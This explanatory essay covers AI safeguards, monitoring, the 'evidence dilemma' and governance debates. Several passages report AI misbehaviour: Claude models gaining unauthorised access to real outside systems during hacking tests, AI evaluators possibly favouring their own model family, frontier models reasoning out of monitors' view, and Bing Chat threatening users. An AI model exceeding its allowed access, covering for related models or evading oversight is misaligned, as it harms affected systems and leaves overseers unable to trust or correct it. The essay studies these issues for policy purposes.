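Since no training method is fully reliable, developers also put safeguards around the model. One filter can block a dangerous request before it reaches the model, and another can check the answer before the user sees it. A person can approve especially risky actions, but reviewing every message is impractical in a service with millions of users, and people who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much. If the model can run code, developers can keep it in a restricted computing environment where mistakes do less damage.

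Several safeguards together can be much stronger than one, as long as they fail for different reasons. If three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only one harmful request in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three miss the same requests, 100 in 1,000 get through, the same as with one filter. The *International AI Safety Report* therefore favours independent layers, but says they are unlikely to be enough for complex systemic risks such as widespread job losses, which a filter cannot prevent.

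Some safeguards apply to content after it leaves the system. Developers can put hidden watermarks in AI-generated images, which software can detect almost perfectly if nobody has tampered with them. In one study, visible warning labels on AI-generated content raised people's detection rate for deepfakes from 10.7% to 21.6%, but they still missed nearly four out of five.

Monitoring has since become harder in one way. Many models write out their reasoning, which developers can check, but the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason to develop monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

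Developers can also miss incidents in their own records. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, and that in August the company found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found no other cases of similar or greater severity. The result is somewhat reassuring, but Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models, and AI evaluators may favour outputs from their own model family.

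### Hardware and privacy

Computer chips could also help with monitoring. Researchers are studying mechanisms that would let a government verify where and when someone used a chip, or what kind of model they ran on it, without relying on the developer's reports. This could help countries check that others are keeping to an agreement while protecting companies' secrets. Some leading chips already had part of the necessary hardware in January 2025, but nobody had shown that the mechanisms worked at scale, and a well-resourced attacker might be able to compromise them.

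Differential privacy adds calibrated noise during training, which mathematically guarantees a limit on how much a model can learn about any one person. But the noise can make the model much less accurate, and the method may not suit general-purpose models trained on text. Developers can instead remove personal details from the training data, which is cheaper but never catches everything. Smaller models can run on a user's phone, so personal requests do not have to go to an outside server, but the most capable models are too large for this.

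### Whether a model can be safe on its own

The last stage of risk management is governance, which includes documenting risks, reporting incidents and deciding who is responsible. The *International AI Safety Report* covers governance fairly briefly, while three of its chapters are about training, monitoring and privacy techniques. A week after the report came out, Dobbe (2025) argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that this technical focus was a mistake.

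Dobbe works at Delft University of Technology in system safety, a field that studies how accidents arise from interactions between technology, people and organisations. He argues that a model cannot be safe or unsafe in isolation, and that the report confuses safety with reliability. A facial recognition system can be highly accurate and still cause serious harm if someone uses it to persecute a group of people. A weather model can make mistakes without endangering aircraft, because new measurements correct its forecasts and pilots are trained to handle sudden changes.

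He also criticised the report's definition of an AI system, which includes models, interfaces and filters but leaves out the user. That definition may lead people to overlook solutions such as staff training or a ban on certain uses. He thought the report's account of malfunctions, which focuses on what users intend, could shift responsibility away from developers, who can foresee faults that users cannot.

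Anthropic's four hacking incidents support his argument. In tests from an outside partner, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. More cautious models might have stopped when they reached real systems, but a correct configuration would have prevented all four incidents whatever the models did.

Part of the disagreement is about emphasis. The International AI Safety Report limited this part of its analysis to technical approaches but said that the wider social system around AI was also key to safety. It recommended system safety by name and covered societal obstacles, including competition and unclear legal liability, in a separate chapter. Dobbe welcomed the support for system safety but noted that the executive summary omitted it. His complaint is fair, since many policymakers will read only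 the summary.

He drew a more radical conclusion, calling safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and suggesting that many safety-critical services should use simpler models or other tools. This is sensible advice for a hospital, which can choose its tools and decide how staff use them. It is less useful against malicious use, because an attacker will not follow a hospital's procedures, and the protections built into the model or the service may be the main obstacle. Model reliability also matters more when people hand work to AI agents. A trained pilot can compensate for a bad forecast, but an agent may act on its own mistake before anyone can correct it.

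## The evidence dilemma and the six questions left open

Governments have to decide what to do about general-purpose AI before anyone can measure its risks well. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts on limited evidence, its measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for stronger evidence, it may be unprepared for the harm or no longer able to prevent it.

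The argument holds only if capabilities and their risks can grow suddenly, and if evidence of a risk arrives later than the risk itself. If risks grew slowly, or evidence arrived quickly, a government could watch a risk develop and respond in time.

The report's example of a leap is students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, so the means of cheating spread almost at once. But cheating requires only a chatbot, and schools can respond afterwards by changing their exams. A biological attack also requires materials and laboratory skill, so a sudden improvement in the information models can provide would not increase that risk as quickly. Hacking is more like cheating in this respect, because most of the work happens on a computer.

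There is good evidence that knowledge of AI risks lags behind the development of new models. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial to learn more about biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

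Some warnings have come sooner. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, lists several from 2025. In February Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger protections against weapons misuse, and it added them in May. In April OpenAI thought its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and three months later it gave ChatGPT agent its "High" rating. Three months was enough for companies that already had a plan, but legislatures typically take years to draft, negotiate and put major laws into effect.

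### When waiting is the better choice

An example with invented numbers, not taken from the International AI Safety Report, shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a harm has a 10% chance of happening and would cost 100, and preventing it costs 3. A government that acts early pays 3 whatever happens. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger never appears, 3 if it appears and a warning comes in time, and 100 if it appears and no warning comes in time.

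If warnings come in time half the time, waiting costs an average of 0.1 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 100) = 5.15, so acting early is better. Other assumptions give different answers:

| How often a warning comes in time | How well the measures work | Cost of acting early | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | Fully | 3 | 5.15 |
| Nine times in ten | Fully | 3 | 1.27 |
| Half the time | Early measures remove half the risk, late ones all of it | 8 | 5.15 |
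| Half the time | Both remove half the risk | 8 | 7.65 |

When the measures work fully, waiting costs less once the chance of a timely warning passes about 72%. Waiting also costs less if early measures remove only half the risk, because the government pays 3 and still faces an average loss of 5. But that comparison favors waiting by assuming that late measures work fully whenever the warning comes in time. If late measures also remove only half the risk, the two options cost nearly the same.

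Better evidence lowers costs in this example. If the measures work fully, raising the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 90% cuts the cost of the cheaper option from 3 to 1.27. Rules that improved the warnings that much would be worth up to 1.73.

### The case for demanding more evidence

The probability of harm is the least well-supported number in any such calculation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who would not act on a guess. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it meaningless to estimate the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence, since there are no past cases to calibrate against. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand what AI adds to the risks of earlier computer systems. Gavin Newsom, California's governor,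 vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 and said policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

A more moderate version comes from *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and others. The article argues that policies that commit a government heavily should require strong evidence of the risk.

One reply is that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. The California report points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. But physicists understand nuclear explosions far better than anyone understands AI models. The comparison shows that predictions can be good evidence, but not whether predictions about AI are good enough.

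A stronger reply, from Casper and colleagues, is that demanding evidence first can stop people from collecting it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers could not learn from the incident. Some harms are also much harder to study than others, and companies that might face regulation fund or employ many of the researchers. Governments that act only on existing evidence will overlook the risks that nobody has studied or disclosed.

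The paper therefore separates rules about what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Although uncertainty can be a reason to delay a ban, it is a reason to require labels sooner. The paper lists 15 rules of the second kind for AI, such as registering advanced models with the government, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By its count, the EU had nine of them fully in place in February 2025 and the US had one.

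One objection is that the paperwork would burden companies. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of it, though this reply is weaker for small companies that have made no such promises. Another objection is that such rules could lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that evidence is supposed to inform such decisions.

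Another limit of these rules is that they mostly provide information, so they reduce the dilemma without removing it. In the invented example, they make a timely warning more likely, but if none comes, the loss is still 100.

The two camps are closer than the argument suggests. Bommasani later became a lead writer of the California report, which quotes the evidence dilemma at length and recommends "evidence-generating" policies much like those on Casper's list. Both men had helped write the International AI Safety Report. The camps still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what developers may build or release.

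Acting too early is also risky. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that inference scaling has made training compute a worse guide to a model's abilities. If a compute limit determines only who has to register, a mistake means some unnecessary forms, but if it determines who may release a model, a mistake could keep a useful product off the market or let a dangerous one through.

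### Triggers and proof of safety

The 2025 report names two approaches that may reduce the dilemma. In one, a company or government decides in advance what it will do if new evidence of a risk appears. For example, a company might promise to add stronger security and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. With these "if-then commitments", companies and governments avoid spending heavily on measures they may never need.

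The other approach requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. This evidence is often a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Safety cases are common in aerospace, defence and railways.

When the evidence is unclear, a developer using a trigger carries on until someone finds evidence of danger, but a developer required to prove safety has to hold back until it can show that the model is safe.

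By 2026 Anthropic was in this position with biological risks. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and applied the stronger protections anyway, in effect treating the lack of proof as reason enough to use them.

This policy is sensible while the protections are affordable. But requiring proof of safety also creates a problem, because nobody can yet guarantee how an advanced model will behave. A strict standard might block every new model, and a loose one might accept a weak argument that is well written.

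Companies have mostly chosen frameworks that trigger safety measures when new evidence of risk appears. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is still little evidence of how well the frameworks work. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some much better than others.

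### Competitive pressure and Anthropic's pause pledge

Companies may also have good reasons to break such promises. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, while answering one more query cost a few cents. In a market like this, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, whoever gets ahead can win most of the customers, which tempts companies to spend less time on safety testing. The temptation is greater if the harm would fall on other people or appear only years later. Governments are similarly tempted to avoid safety rules that they believe would let other countries get ahead.

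The International AI Safety Report drew its evidence on safety spending from economic theory and other industries. Early airlines with thin profit margins, for example, sometimes cut corners on safety procedures. There were no direct studies of safety spending in the AI market, and the report acknowledged that companies have a reason to be careful because a dangerous product can ruin their reputation.

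In February 2026, for example, Anthropic, which in 2023 had been the first company to publish a safety framework, dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The commitment had implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards could not keep up. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

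Besides competition, Anthropic said that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean expensive safeguards or even a pause.

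The pledge had also been weaker than it looked. Since its second version, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to reach the same threshold.

Anthropic kept its existing protections. It turned some stronger ones it had planned, such as security against theft by state-backed hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

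Williams and Freund came to see the change fairly positively, because they thought it better for the company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports a harsher view, that Anthropic had broken its word and that AI companies' safety commitments are now worthless.

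That goes too far, since the old policy did lead Anthropic to build better filters against weapons misuse and turn them on in May 2025. But the cost of those filters was reasonable. Anthropic backed away from the pledge over safeguards that would be very expensive and that competitors might not adopt. A trigger would matter most in such cases. A law could help here because, unlike one company's promise, it would also bind competitors.

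### The six open questions

The 2025 report lists six questions on which researchers broadly agreed that progress would help:

1. How quickly will general-purpose AI advance, and how can researchers reliably measure its progress?
2. What risk thresholds should trigger protective measures?
3. How can policymakers get the information about AI that matters for public safety?
4. How can companies, researchers and governments reliably assess the risks?
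5. How do the models work internally?
6. How can developers design models that behave reliably?

The question about thresholds is still open. Most companies' frameworks set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Some, including those of xAI and the start-up Magic, use test scores as thresholds, but these scores measure capability, not risk. Meta's framework rules out releasing a model with a "High" risk rating, but Meta decides the rating. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as of February 2026 there was no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

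Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic used to have one threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and a higher one for a model that would dramatically speed up AI progress. In February 2026 it replaced both with a single threshold for a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously interpreted the higher threshold this way.

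### Access to information

Policymakers cannot set or enforce a threshold without knowing what the models can do, and the companies know much more about this than anyone else. They often share little before release, citing both commercial and safety reasons. Copyright lawsuits have made them more secretive about training data, which makes outside safety research harder. Leading companies also use models internally that are more capable than the public ones. Outside scientists cannot simply build their own for comparison, because the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

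Companies may have a reason not to look for problems. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice to businesses not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If the law required companies to document risks, leaving them unrecorded would no longer protect the companies.

Outside evaluators have been getting more access, with conditions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could use a version without the usual safeguards and read the model's raw chain of thought, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. It draws on a draft of the company's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of the report.

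According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessments help confirm a company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. But governments and the public learn only what the evaluators publish, and both companies gave the evaluators access voluntarily.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, which is close to what Casper and colleagues had asked for.

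But SB 53 sets no level of risk that companies must stay below. Anthropic meets its legal duties with a separate compliance framework, and the law did not stop it from dropping its pause pledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is too early to judge what such laws will achieve.

### From Paris to the UN panel

The political mood had already changed when governments received the 2025 report. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The US and the UK declined to sign the closing declaration, but the UK, which had commissioned the report, complained that it did too little on national security and global governance.

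The evidence dilemma also applied to the report, because a yearly summary could not keep up with the technology. Bengio's team therefore published two shorter Key Updates in October and November 2025. One covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the other covered safeguards and risk management.

The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. Its overall aim is to help policymakers with the evidence dilemma, which was one of many key findings in the 2025 edition. It adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. OpenAI, which was missing from the first edition's reviewers, is listed as a reviewer of the second.

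The new edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It includes scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers something more definite than a wide range of possible futures.

A later edition of the report narrowed its scope, partly to complement the UN's scientific panel, which the General Assembly established in August 2025 and which can take up the broader concerns.
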